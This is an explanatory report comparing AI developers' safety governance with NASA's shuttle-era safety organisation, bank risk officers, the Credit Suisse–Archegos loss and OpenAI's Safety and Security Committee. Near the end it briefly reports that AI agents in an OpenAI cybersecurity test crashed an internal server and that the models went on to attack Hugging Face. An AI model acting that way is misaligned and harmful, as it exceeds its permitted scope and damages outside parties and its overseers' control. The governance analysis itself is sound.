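SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion. For governance, that score was 75%, and it exceeded the median by more than in any other area of the study. SaferAI suggests that companies could close much of this gap with existing practices, because banks and nuclear operators have long used risk committees and internal auditors. By contrast, some of the technical work on measuring AI risks may require methods that nobody has developed yet.

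In their frameworks, the companies did best at explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. They did much worse at explaining who may challenge the decision, with seven scoring 10% or less. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and the only high score was 75%, for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Only G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, had set up a formal risk committee of managers.

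OpenAI's scores depend heavily on which right a criterion measures. Its Safety Advisory Group earned 90% as an advisory committee, but OpenAI got 50% on the ability to challenge management, and SaferAI noted that OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group. The 50% was still the highest score on that criterion, shared with G42 and the chipmaker Nvidia.

SaferAI scored what companies have published, and a company may do more or less than that. G42 scored three times as high as Google DeepMind, but SaferAI points out that companies with less advanced models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. The scores also depend partly on the researchers' judgement, and some are already out of date. Anthropic released version 3 of its policy while SaferAI was still writing, so Anthropic's high score for its officer applies to the earlier policy.

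## NASA's safety organisation before and after two shuttle accidents

On paper, NASA in the 1980s did much of what AI developers now promise in their safety frameworks. It reviewed every shuttle before launch, kept a list of the parts whose failure could kill the crew, and had safety offices at its headquarters and main centres. NASA launched Challenger on 28 January 1986, and a leaking joint in a booster rocket destroyed the shuttle and killed all seven people on board. Nobody had consulted the safety staff, so managers did not have to overrule them.

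The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, titled its chapter on NASA's safety staff "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, the commissioners realised that no witness had mentioned the safety staff.

### Where the safety staff sat in 1986

The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, argued for a delay because they feared that the unusually cold weather would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. Managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, challenged this argument in a teleconference, and Thiokol's executives withdrew it. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. The team that made the main decisions during the next day's countdown didn't include one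 either.

The Rogers Commission found that most safety staff worked for the people they were supposed to check. Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to the supervisors who had to get shuttles ready for launch. NASA's chief engineer, at headquarters, was responsible for safety overall and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

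The safety staff also missed a lot of information. In 1983 the Johnson Space Center in Houston, which managed the shuttle programme, stopped requiring Marshall to report most of its safety problems. Johnson's safety director had proposed the change to streamline the paperwork. In 1984 and 1985, Marshall sent only one copy of its monthly problem reports to Johnson, and it went to an engineer in flight control, not to the safety directorate.

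Marshall's safety staff had the most important data and did not analyse it, so better mailing lists would not have been enough. The O-rings in the joint that later failed on Challenger were damaged on only one of the first nine shuttle flights but on more than half of the next 16. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's head of reliability and quality, told the commission that his staff had not put the data together properly, and that when you do, it "just jumps off the page at you". NASA had declared the shuttle operational in 1982 and assumed that routine flights would need less safety work, so Marshall's safety staff shrank while the number of flights grew.

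### Reviewers who depended on the programme for money

The commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office in July 1986, but its head got no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere in the agency, and the programmes and centres still funded those staff.

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch 16 days earlier. Investigators quickly traced the accident to the foam, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) placed as much of the blame on NASA's organisation.

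The shuttle programme "bought" safety services from NASA's centres, and its budget affected how much it could buy, so safety experts depended on the programme for their livelihoods. (Boeing employees who check aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator have a similar conflict, since Boeing pays them.) Government auditors had warned NASA about this arrangement in 1990 and suggested paying safety staff from a central budget, but NASA still had not done so 13 years later.

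The programme also controlled much of what the safety staff did. It decided how much safety and engineering oversight it needed, and NASA had cut mandatory inspections by more than half. One division chief at Johnson advised the programme on safety and also ran the review that was supposed to give headquarters an independent opinion, so he was in effect assessing his own work.

The headquarters safety office could stop a launch by refusing to sign the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly, a power many AI evaluators lack. But the safety organisation couldn't carry out detailed analyses without the shuttle programme's help, so it had little evidence to justify refusing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, safety staff could either rubber-stamp the programme's engineering or argue against it in a meeting where the other side almost always had more information.

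### Who had to prove what

Safety staff belonged to both the engineering team that studied the foam strike on Columbia and the management team that ran the mission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they were largely silent in both teams' meetings.

The engineers studying the strike wanted pictures of the wing, but programme managers refused to request them. Long before anyone had analysed the strike, the managers were treating any damage as something to repair after landing. To change their minds, the engineers had to show that the wing was probably damaged, which they could not do without pictures.

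The engineers had to rely on a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Their first briefing took 40 minutes, even after cuts to fit the schedule. When the subject reached the mission's managers, it was a three-minute agenda item.

According to the board, NASA had reversed the burden of proof. People who want to go ahead with a dangerous activity should have to show that it is safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversal in 1986, when Marshall's managers seemed to want proof that the boosters would fail. The NNSA, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, later listed "proving operations are safe" among ten lessons for its own work.

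The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. It hardly matters who has to prove what when engineers have clear pictures of a hole in the wing, but without pictures, the burden of proof decides the outcome. If the managers had been required to prove that the wing was safe, someone would have had to get the pictures first.

A rule requiring proof that a spacecraft is safe can't be absolute, because nobody can prove perfect safety and enforcing the rule strictly would end human spaceflight. To be workable, the rule has to specify how much evidence is enough, and reviewers must be able to collect evidence themselves. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said that NASA's safety experts should have had the authority to test how much impact the wing's leading edge could take. The board ran such a test after the accident by firing foam at a wing panel, and the foam punched a large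 hole in it.

### What the US Navy did differently

The board compared NASA with two Navy programmes. Naval Reactors is responsible for the nuclear reactors on warships, and SUBSAFE sets and checks the requirements that keep submarines from flooding. The Navy started SUBSAFE two months after it lost the submarine Thresher in 1963. By 2003 its warships had operated reactors for a total of more than 5,500 years without a reactor accident.

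The main difference was who controlled the technical requirements. A shuttle manager was responsible for the schedule, the budget and the safety requirements, and could agree to *waive* a requirement, which means flying without meeting it. A submarine programme manager could not relax a SUBSAFE requirement without approval from both the organisation that set the requirements and the one that checked compliance. He could argue that a requirement was too strict, but he had to persuade people who would gain nothing from an earlier launch.

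These people were also working engineers. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that he was the authority for SUBSAFE's technical requirements. He ran ship design, integration and engineering for the naval command that builds submarines. The Navy had separated technical decisions from cost and schedule but left them with the people who understood the technology.

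The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years, so he can risk being unpopular. (Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by comparison, need approval from the company's leaders to stay for more than one year.) Naval Reactors also expected people to voice minority opinions, and if nobody disagreed, managers had to examine the proposal critically themselves.

A third example, with better data, was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company with its own laboratories that independently verified that US Air Force rockets were ready for launch. About 2.9% of those launches failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial ones. The board attributed much of the difference to the independent checks. But the Air Force may also have bought more proven rockets or spent more on each launch, so the checks may explain only part of the gap.

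The board picked all three organisations because they were successful, which weakens the comparison. An organisation with an equally independent technical authority but a poor safety record would not have been on its list. The Navy also had many similar submarines to learn from, while NASA had only a few experimental shuttles. The comparison still shows that an organisation can take control of safety requirements away from its project managers and continue to build and operate complicated machines for decades.

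### What a technical authority was meant to own

The board recommended an independent *technical authority* that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements. It would write the standards, keep the hazard reports, analyse trends and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

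The authority would also be the only body that could grant waivers. The shuttle had 4,222 listed items whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in the previous ten years. At ten a week, reviewing them all would have taken the authority over six years, so it would have needed many more engineers as well as the right to refuse waivers.

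The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, an event outside normal experience that NASA had to investigate. Foam had hit shuttles for 22 years, but only the strikes that NASA declared anomalies went into its main problem database. Someone who searched the database for a trend would have found far fewer strikes than had happened. A product manager who can decide which test failures count as safety incidents has a similar power over an evaluator's statistics.

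In 2002, before the accident, a task force suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch. The board called this imperfect, but agreed that such a body should be able to halt preparations for a flight. The technical authority would have had more influence than a keyholder because it would have set the requirements years before anyone asked it to approve a launch.

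### How a disagreement climbs at NASA

NASA eventually set up three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and astronauts' health. Each runs from a senior official at headquarters down to people who work alongside a programme. These people do not report to the programme manager, and the programme does not pay for their work as technical authorities. The manager still runs the programme and answers for its results, but needs their agreement before accepting a serious safety risk. Astronauts, or someone who speaks for them, must also consent to risks to their lives.

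In 2003 NASA also created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, based at its Langley centre in Virginia. Specialists from inside and outside the agency run tests and analyses there that don't depend on the programme's own engineers. Before the Columbia accident, safety staff had no comparable source of a second opinion.

NASA's third change was a procedure for formal dissent. Suppose the chief engineer for a spacecraft thinks its thrusters need another month of tests, and the programme manager wants to fly now. The engineer can agree, disagree but support the manager's decision, or dissent formally. If she dissents, the two write down the facts they agree on, then their separate arguments and recommendations. They take the document to the next level of management on both sides, usually including her superior in engineering and his in the programme. If the disagreement continues, it goes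 up another level, and can go as far as NASA's administrator. The engineer then receives the decision in writing.

The joint statement of facts stops each side from sending its own slides to its own boss. The procedure also makes objecting less personally risky, because dissent becomes a normal part of the job. But managers may go ahead at their own risk while a dissent is still moving up the chain of command, provided they inform the level above. This does little harm when they are ordering parts, but when they are about to launch, the dissent is useless unless the people above them respond at once.

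Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia board, warned Congress that pressure over cost and schedule would return within 18 months, SpaceNews reported. He said NASA should by then have a settled way to raise and resolve disputes without top managers having to step in.

### Independent reviewers who lose touch

Like the DHS civil rights office, an independent technical authority risks capture if it works closely with the programme and losing touch with it if it works separately. The Columbia board worried that, under the old system, quality staff at Kennedy would become too "familiar" with the work they checked, and it found that NASA's system safety engineers were too cut off from mainstream engineering to influence designs.

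NASA set up its first technical authority in 2005 and tended to keep it separate from the programmes. Senior engineers held "warrants" to make decisions on particular technical subjects and answered to the agency's chief engineer for those decisions. In 2006 NASA replaced this system and placed the engineering authority within its centres' engineering departments. A programme's chief engineer could then attend its daily meetings and still have a boss, a budget and a career outside the programme.

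This was a sensible answer to the problem of losing touch, but it made capture easier. A chief engineer's centre may want the programme's work, even if the programme doesn't pay her. NASA relied on the dissent procedure and the Engineering and Safety Center to correct for this, but both help only if somebody decides to use them, and a chief engineer who sincerely agrees with the programme manager has no reason to.

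### Starliner

The first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule was a hard test of this system. In June 2024 the capsule took astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station. Five of its thrusters failed during the approach, and for a time it could not move forward to dock. The Space Review reported that, after weeks of argument about whether the capsule could bring the astronauts home safely, NASA's leaders decided on 24 August to send it back empty. Wilmore and Williams returned in March 2025 on a SpaceX capsule.

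NASA's decision to return Starliner without a crew looks sound in hindsight. The Space Review's *We failed them* explains that another thruster failed during the return, leaving no backup for control in one direction. If the last thruster had also failed, a crew on board would have died. It kept working and Starliner landed safely, so NASA avoided a risk rather than a certain disaster.

An independent team that interviewed 66 people found that NASA had reached this decision in a very unhealthy way. NASA published the team's 312-page report, with many technical details blacked out, in February 2026. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes its findings that the technical authorities and other groups within NASA felt the programme undervalued or ignored their views, and that it took "governance intervention" to get more data analysed before the final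 decision. Programme leaders seemed to have made up their minds already. One interviewee recalled colleagues asking why they should bother to object.

Gehman had hoped to avoid this kind of rescue by senior managers. But a dissent procedure is supposed to bring in senior managers, so their intervention may be a sign that the procedure was working. That depends on whether an engineer filed a dissent or a senior manager happened to notice the trouble, which is unclear from the quoted passage. In either case, the technical authorities were present and had enough support from above to get more analysis, which Columbia's engineers never managed.

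Some interviewees also felt that they had to show Starliner was unsafe, instead of Boeing having to show it was safe. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts that Congress created after a fatal fire in 1967, had observed the meetings. According to The Spokesman-Review, it instead praised NASA for presuming risk and demanding proof of safety. Both accounts could be accurate if the early meetings favoured bringing the crew back on Starliner and the final decision applied a stricter standard.

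The panel warned that NASA had to define more clearly who was in charge. The mission's management meetings had no published agenda, so people attended every one in case it decided the crew's return. Any procedure for taking a concern to more senior managers is harder to use if staff don't know who will make the decision or when.

The more serious failure came before the launch, when NASA accepted the risk of thruster failures without resolving the underlying overheating problem. Thrusters had also failed on Starliner's two uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. NASA had technical authorities, an Engineering and Safety Center and a dissent procedure throughout that time.

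The investigators pointed to two causes that new reporting lines would not fix. The first was that NASA had bought Starliner flights as a service and had limited involvement in the design. Aerospace America quotes their finding that this left the agency without the knowledge "required to confidently certify" a spacecraft for human use. A technical authority with its own budget can still depend on the contractor for most of what it knows. The second cause was that the programme badly wanted two companies that could fly astronauts, so that NASA wouldn't depend on SpaceX alone. That was partly a safety goal, which probably made it harder to argue against.

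Schedule pressure also lasted much longer than a normal launch campaign. Because the launch date kept slipping, the programme spent 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight within six months of a planned launch. When a launch is constantly three months away, an evaluator who asks for three more weeks will nearly always sound unreasonable.

Jared Isaacman, who had become NASA's administrator by the time the report came out, accepted its findings and said that leadership had failed at every level up to his predecessor. That was candid, but he had less to lose by saying it than the people who ran the mission would have had. The interviews also took place after everyone knew about the thruster failures, when earlier doubts were easier to remember. Even so, the technical authorities' complaint is hard to dismiss because NASA itself published it.

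### Fewer people since 2025

In 2025, about 4,000 NASA employees, roughly a fifth of its workforce, accepted offers to leave. That July, hundreds of current and former staff supported an open letter called the Voyager Declaration, which objected to changing the technical authorities for any reason other than safety. Starliner's crewed flight took place before these departures, so it isn't evidence of how well the system works with fewer people. It is also unclear from the total how many of those who left were technical authorities or safety engineers.

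Both shuttle investigations give reasons for concern about staff losses. Marshall's safety staff was shrinking when it missed the trend in O-ring damage. Before Columbia's last flight, Boeing moved the team that used the Crater model from California to Houston, and few experienced engineers were willing to go. In October 2002, the shuttle programme predicted that the move would increase the risk to missions through the end of 2003. Columbia's last flight, launched in January 2003, was the first for which the Houston engineers did the analysis without guidance from California. They used the model far outside its limits, and none of the safety staff checked their work.

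## Rank and reporting lines at banks and other employers

NASA's safety staff got their funding from the programmes they checked, and both shuttle inquiries recommended that they report to someone more senior. But two accidents can't show how much an oversight officer's rank and reporting line usually matter. Banks are a better test because there are hundreds of them, they publish what their top executives earn, and they all went through the same financial crisis in 2007 and 2008. A bank's closest equivalent to the head of an AI oversight team is its chief risk officer, an executive who looks for dangers across the bank but does not run its lending or trading.

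### Scoring 72 banks on their risk management

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 American bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. They used annual reports and similar documents to score the strength of each company's risk management every year. Five of the score's six parts rose a lot over the years studied.

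| Part of the score | 1994 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| A chief risk officer, or someone with an equivalent job, covers the whole company | 40% | 100% |
| That person is an executive officer | 29% | 65% |
| That person is among the five best-paid executives | 11% | 44% |
| That person's pay as a share of the chief executive's (average) | 20% | 31% |
| An independent director on the board's risk committee has experience in finance | 31% | 57% |

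The sixth part is whether the board's risk committee met more often than the average for all the banks.

Companies have to publish the pay of only their five best-paid executives, so Ellul and Yerramilli had to estimate many risk officers' pay. If the fifth-best-paid executive earned 30% as much as the chief executive, they assumed a risk officer outside the top five earned 29%. This probably made some weak risk officers look stronger than they were.

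They combined the six parts using principal component analysis, which weights each part so that the total captures as much of the variation among banks as possible. Parts that tend to occur together get more weight, so the weights don't show which features reduce risk.

For 2005 and 2006, Wells Fargo had an average score of 1.27 and JPMorgan Chase 1.18, while Citigroup, which later needed a government rescue, averaged 0.48. Wachovia scored 0.83, above the average of about 0.67, but still had to sell itself to Wells Fargo in 2008.

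Ellul and Yerramilli measured danger mainly by *tail risk*, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7%. Between 1995 and 2010, banks with higher scores had lower tail risk the following year, after they adjusted for size, profits, loans and other characteristics. A score 0.28 points higher, a little less than the gap between Citigroup and Bank of America, went with about 5% lower tail risk. When they compared each bank with itself in other years, the difference was 13%, enough to reduce the average loss on those worst days from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

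Banks with higher scores before the crisis also had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits during it. It's less clear what their risk officers did to bring this about. These banks seemed to own fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis, but the difference disappeared when Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the biggest banks' very large holdings. Banks with high scores also didn't trade significantly fewer derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults.

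### Reporting to the board or the chief executive

A well-paid risk officer may still be unable to stop a chief executive. Ellul and Yerramilli mention David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, who tried to warn senior managers about subprime loans but could not restrain them. Someone in his position might be more effective if they reported directly to the board.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) tested this idea in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They compared how 372 American banks were run in 2006 with their share returns and return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks did significantly better than others if their risk officer reported to the board, and significantly worse if the officer reported to the chief executive.

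This is the most direct evidence that reporting lines matter, but it probably comes from a small number of banks. Most banks had no chief risk officer before the crisis, and only 49 of the 372 in the study had one on the executive board. Most of the study's other measures of risk management had no significant relationship with performance. Banks with more independent boards did no better, and on some measures they did worse. If a direct line to the board protected banks, it may therefore have done so by giving directors information they would not otherwise have received.

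Share returns are also an imperfect measure of a risk officer's work. Aebi and colleagues point out that a powerful risk officer may reduce returns in good years by turning down profitable risks. They studied a crisis because that is when such caution should benefit shareholders. Shareholders would also want to know how much it had cost them before the crisis.

Ellul and Yerramilli's results suggest that board oversight may matter more than the risk officer's rank. They split their score into the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight, which they judged by its risk committee's experience and number of meetings. Lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in the crisis were associated mainly with better board oversight, while higher profits were associated mainly with higher relative pay for the risk officer. But when they compared each bank with itself over the longer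 period, neither measure alone was significantly related to tail risk. An AI developer therefore can't infer from these banks that promoting its head of safety would be enough to make its products safer.

### Do careful banks appoint stronger officers?

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because banks choose their own risk officers. A cautious bank may avoid dangerous loans and also give its risk officer a high rank, even if the rank makes no difference to the loans.

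Suppose 50 careful banks lose 4% on their bad days and 50 aggressive banks lose 6%. The risk officer's rank has no effect on these losses, but 40 of the careful banks and only 10 of the aggressive ones have a high-ranking officer. The banks with high-ranking officers lose 4.4% on average, and the others lose 5.6%. A researcher who could not observe how careful each bank was might attribute the whole difference of 1.2 percentage points to the officers' rank.

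The bias can also run the other way. A bank that plans to take more risk needs a strong risk officer more, so the best officers may work at the most dangerous banks and appear ineffective. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of both patterns. Banks that traded more derivatives had higher scores. But the banks that lost the most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had lower scores over the following decade and did not improve more than other banks. They seem to have been careless before the crisis and to have learned little from their losses.

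Comparing a bank with itself over time removes lasting differences of this kind, but not the effect of a change in its approach to risk. If a new chief executive sells risky assets and promotes the risk officer in the same year, the promotion will appear to have made the bank safer.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this problem by predicting each bank's score from the average improvement in risk management between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size, which should not depend on any one chief executive's attitude to risk. Higher predicted scores still went with lower tail risk, though the statistical evidence was weaker. Banks of similar size may also face similar pressure from regulators, which could affect both their scores and their risks. Ellul and Yerramilli think that strong risk officers restrain banks and that changes in banks' appetite for risk also explain part of the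 pattern. They say the two are very difficult to separate.

### When the law required a risk officer

A law can provide a better test by making banks appoint risk officers they had not chosen to have. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 led to rules requiring publicly traded American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on their board. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported directly to both the chief executive and the committee.

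*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compares banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them. For risk committees, it compares 14 banks that had to create one with 38 that already had one. Share prices became less volatile in both groups after the law passed, but the new committees had no detectable effect of their own.

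The researchers could compare only four banks that had to appoint a risk officer with 19 that already had one. Volatility fell less at the four banks, and the difference was equal to 23% of a typical bank's volatility. This difference disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. Volatility had risen more in the crisis at the banks that already had risk officers, so it had further to fall afterwards. Four banks are also too few to show whether the new officers made their banks riskier.

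The researchers later extended their data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the test, using different measures of risk and different comparison groups. Their post *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports a significant reduction in risk in 3% of the versions, a significant increase in 14% and no significant effect in 83%. Even if the law had done nothing, chance would produce a few significant results in both directions. The 14% is more than a few, but these 17 or so results should not count as separate findings, because many of the versions reuse the same small group of banks.

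These results are compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's because the two studies address different questions. Every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had some kind of risk officer by 2008, partly because the researchers counted chief credit officers and others with similar company-wide duties. By then, their score mostly separated strong officers and committees from weak ones. Dodd-Frank required banks to have the officer and the committee, but it could not make executives listen to them. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have filled the posts without giving them any power. They also say their results can't show whether a bank becomes safer when it voluntarily has a risk committee.

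Requiring a bank to create an oversight office therefore seems to do little by itself. A more powerful office may do more, but the evidence for that comes from banks that were willing to grant the power. Similarly, if the AI developers whose safety officers rank highest turn out to have the fewest accidents, the reason may be that careful companies are more likely to give safety officers high rank.

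### Risk officers and risky derivatives

Some risk officers may have encouraged the risks they were supposed to control. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examines why banks bought far more new and untested derivatives after many of them had appointed chief risk officers. The study covered the 157 largest American banks, according to *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), a blog post from the risk-management company Ncontracts. Between 1995 and 2010, banks that appointed a risk officer went on to use more of these derivatives.

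The three sociologists give two explanations. The first is that risk officers wanted to be useful to the business. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell says they "rebranded themselves" as people who could increase profits. Banks kept cushions against losses, and the new risk officers regarded part of these cushions as waste. They promoted derivatives as a way to raise a bank's risk to the limit the rules allowed.

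The second explanation is *moral licensing*, in which doing something responsible makes people feel freer to behave irresponsibly afterwards. According to the University of Toronto's account of the research, hiring a risk officer may have led other managers to think somebody else was dealing with risk, so they had less reason to police themselves. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of separated tasks leaves out this drawback, but a risk officer can't check every trade and needs the traders to be careful too.

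These explanations call for different remedies. If risk officers are too keen to please, a bank could stop rewarding them for profits. Ellul and Yerramilli had a similar concern when they left share awards out of their measure of the risk officer's pay: an officer who gains from a rising share price has less incentive to restrain traders. If other managers have become careless, the bank needs to keep holding them responsible for their own risks, however good its risk officer is.

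Selection is a problem here as well. A bank planning to expand its derivatives business had good reason to hire a risk officer, so the plan may have led to the appointment. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no significant effect on derivatives trading when the law forced banks to appoint risk officers, but again they had only four such banks.

This research doesn't directly contradict Ellul and Yerramilli either. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin measured banks' use of derivatives after they appointed a risk officer, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli compared losses at banks with stronger and weaker risk management. A newly appointed officer with little power might approve more derivatives to win over the traders, while a well-established one might keep the bank's losses down.

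An AI safety officer could face the same temptation as the banks' risk officers. Suppose a developer's safety framework forbids releasing a model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous abilities, and the company, to be safe, has never released one that scores above 35. A safety officer could make herself popular by showing that the company can release a model that scores 48. She would be using her expertise and following the framework, but the company would lose most of its margin for error.

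### Making somebody responsible for diversity

Research on a different neglected objective, getting more women and black people into management, gives more reason to create an oversight office. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) combined a survey about employers' programmes for doing this with data that 708 private American workplaces had reported to the government between 1971 and 2002. Dobbin also worked on the study of risk officers, so he has found both good and bad results from such appointments.

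The diversity programmes that worked best made somebody responsible for results. After a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 19%, a black woman by about 27%, and a black man by about 12%. Full-time diversity staff raised the odds by 11% to 14% for each of these groups, less than committees did for women but slightly more for black men. Training managers about diversity and judging them on it in performance reviews did little on average, but both worked better at workplaces that had also made a person or a committee responsible.

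These effects are modest in absolute terms. If white women held 10% of management jobs, a 19% rise in the odds would bring their share to about 11.7%. Even so, the comparison is useful to an AI developer choosing between training its product managers in safety and making a particular group responsible for it. Committees may have done more for women than diversity staff did because they often included managers from several departments, who could change hiring and promotion there.

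The researchers compared each workplace with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between employers. But an employer that suddenly became serious about diversity might set up a committee and start promoting more women in the same year, even if the committee itself had no effect. The survey also relied on people remembering when programmes had begun, sometimes decades earlier. A diversity committee can easily count how many managers are women, but an AI safety team is harder to make responsible for results because it can't count the accidents that didn't happen.

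### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Even a risk officer who is one of a bank's top executives can't help if problems never reach her. Credit Suisse, a large Swiss bank, had a risk officer of that rank in March 2021, when it lost about $5.5 billion on a single client, Archegos Capital Management. Archegos was an investment firm that managed Bill Hwang's fortune and used banks' money to make huge bets on a few companies' shares. When those shares fell, it could not pay what it owed.

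Credit Suisse's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate the bank's dealings with Archegos, and published the firm's report in July 2021. The bank's risk staff had noticed the danger long before Archegos collapsed. One limit capped the bank's potential exposure to Archegos at $20 million, but during 2020 the exposure grew to more than ten times that. The bank also estimated what it might lose if markets fell sharply, and the estimate was more than double a separate limit of $250 million.

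Analysts reported these breaches, and a committee of senior business and risk managers discussed Archegos in September 2020 and again on 8 March 2021. But the bank did not make Archegos provide enough collateral, the money or securities a client hands over to cover possible losses. Instead, it tried to negotiate new terms that would raise the required collateral as the bets became riskier. Archegos kept putting off the discussions. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos, which collapsed a week later.

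At Credit Suisse, the business that served Archegos had its own risk team, whose head had come from sales and had previously looked after Archegos as a client. The bank's chief risk officer learned about the exposure only in the week Archegos collapsed. Ellul and Yerramilli's measures would have rated Credit Suisse higher because she sat on the executive board, although her seat made no difference to how the bank handled Archegos before that week.

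Credit Suisse also had a weak commercial reason to be patient. Archegos had brought it only about $16 million in revenue in 2020, a tiny sum beside the eventual loss. Paul, Weiss found no fraud but blamed managers in both the business and the risk function, who had treated the breaches as something to sort out over time.

An exposure ten times its limit was clear without hindsight, even though the investigators' knowledge of the outcome makes any warning look clearer than it did at the time. The analysts had measured the risk correctly and told their superiors, but the bank could still keep trading with Archegos while everyone discussed what to do. If breaching the limit had automatically stopped new trades, the analysts would not have needed a senior officer's help to enforce it.

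## Boards, laws and regulators that back an internal team

When managers put off acting on an evaluator's warning, as managers at Credit Suisse did, she is in a stronger position if people they don't control will back her. Those people can help only if they find out about the problem. A board committee can hear her objection after the vice-president has rejected it. A law against retaliation makes it risky to dismiss her, and an agreement with a state can make it hard to abolish the committee she appeals to. If the law also requires the company to follow its own safety rules, her written objection could later show that managers knew they were breaking them.

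### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI started as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The nonprofit still controls the corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and agreed not to oppose it in return for conditions that OpenAI accepted. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains California's conditions.

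The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Under the memorandum, it has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. No executive can override it. The nonprofit could reduce the committee's authority, but it would have to notify California's attorney general in advance.

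When OpenAI's directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They must ignore shareholders' financial interests, so they may not take into account an executive's argument that a delay would cost investors money.

Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, chairs the committee. He can't be a director of the company, but he may attend all its board meetings. According to Fortune (2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. They also protect the committee, because OpenAI can't end the memorandum without California's written consent, and either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's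 *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, found this encouraging but pointed out that the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked for little that they objected to.

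Kolter has the right to receive what the company regularly sends its board, and anything else the board gets about AI safety. That won't help him find a problem if managers don't tell the board about it.

The events before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face show how much managers may have to report to the committee. On 27 June 2026, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents in the test crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and the attack came within a week. The committee has authority over development as well as release, so it could have demanded a pause, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems.

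The committee's members are part-time directors, so having its own staff would help. The memorandum obliges the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement between the two. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for its grant-making. OpenAI may have lent the committee staff without announcing it.

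The two boards also had nearly the same members. Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, and the conditions gave OpenAI a year to add at least one more such director. Two directors who joined both boards after the restructuring run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. A director who approves a safety delay on one board may have to explain the lost revenue on the other.

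In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. If he stays off the company's board, he would also be the second independent director the conditions require. A director who has access to test logs and can interpret them depends less on managers' summaries.

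### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

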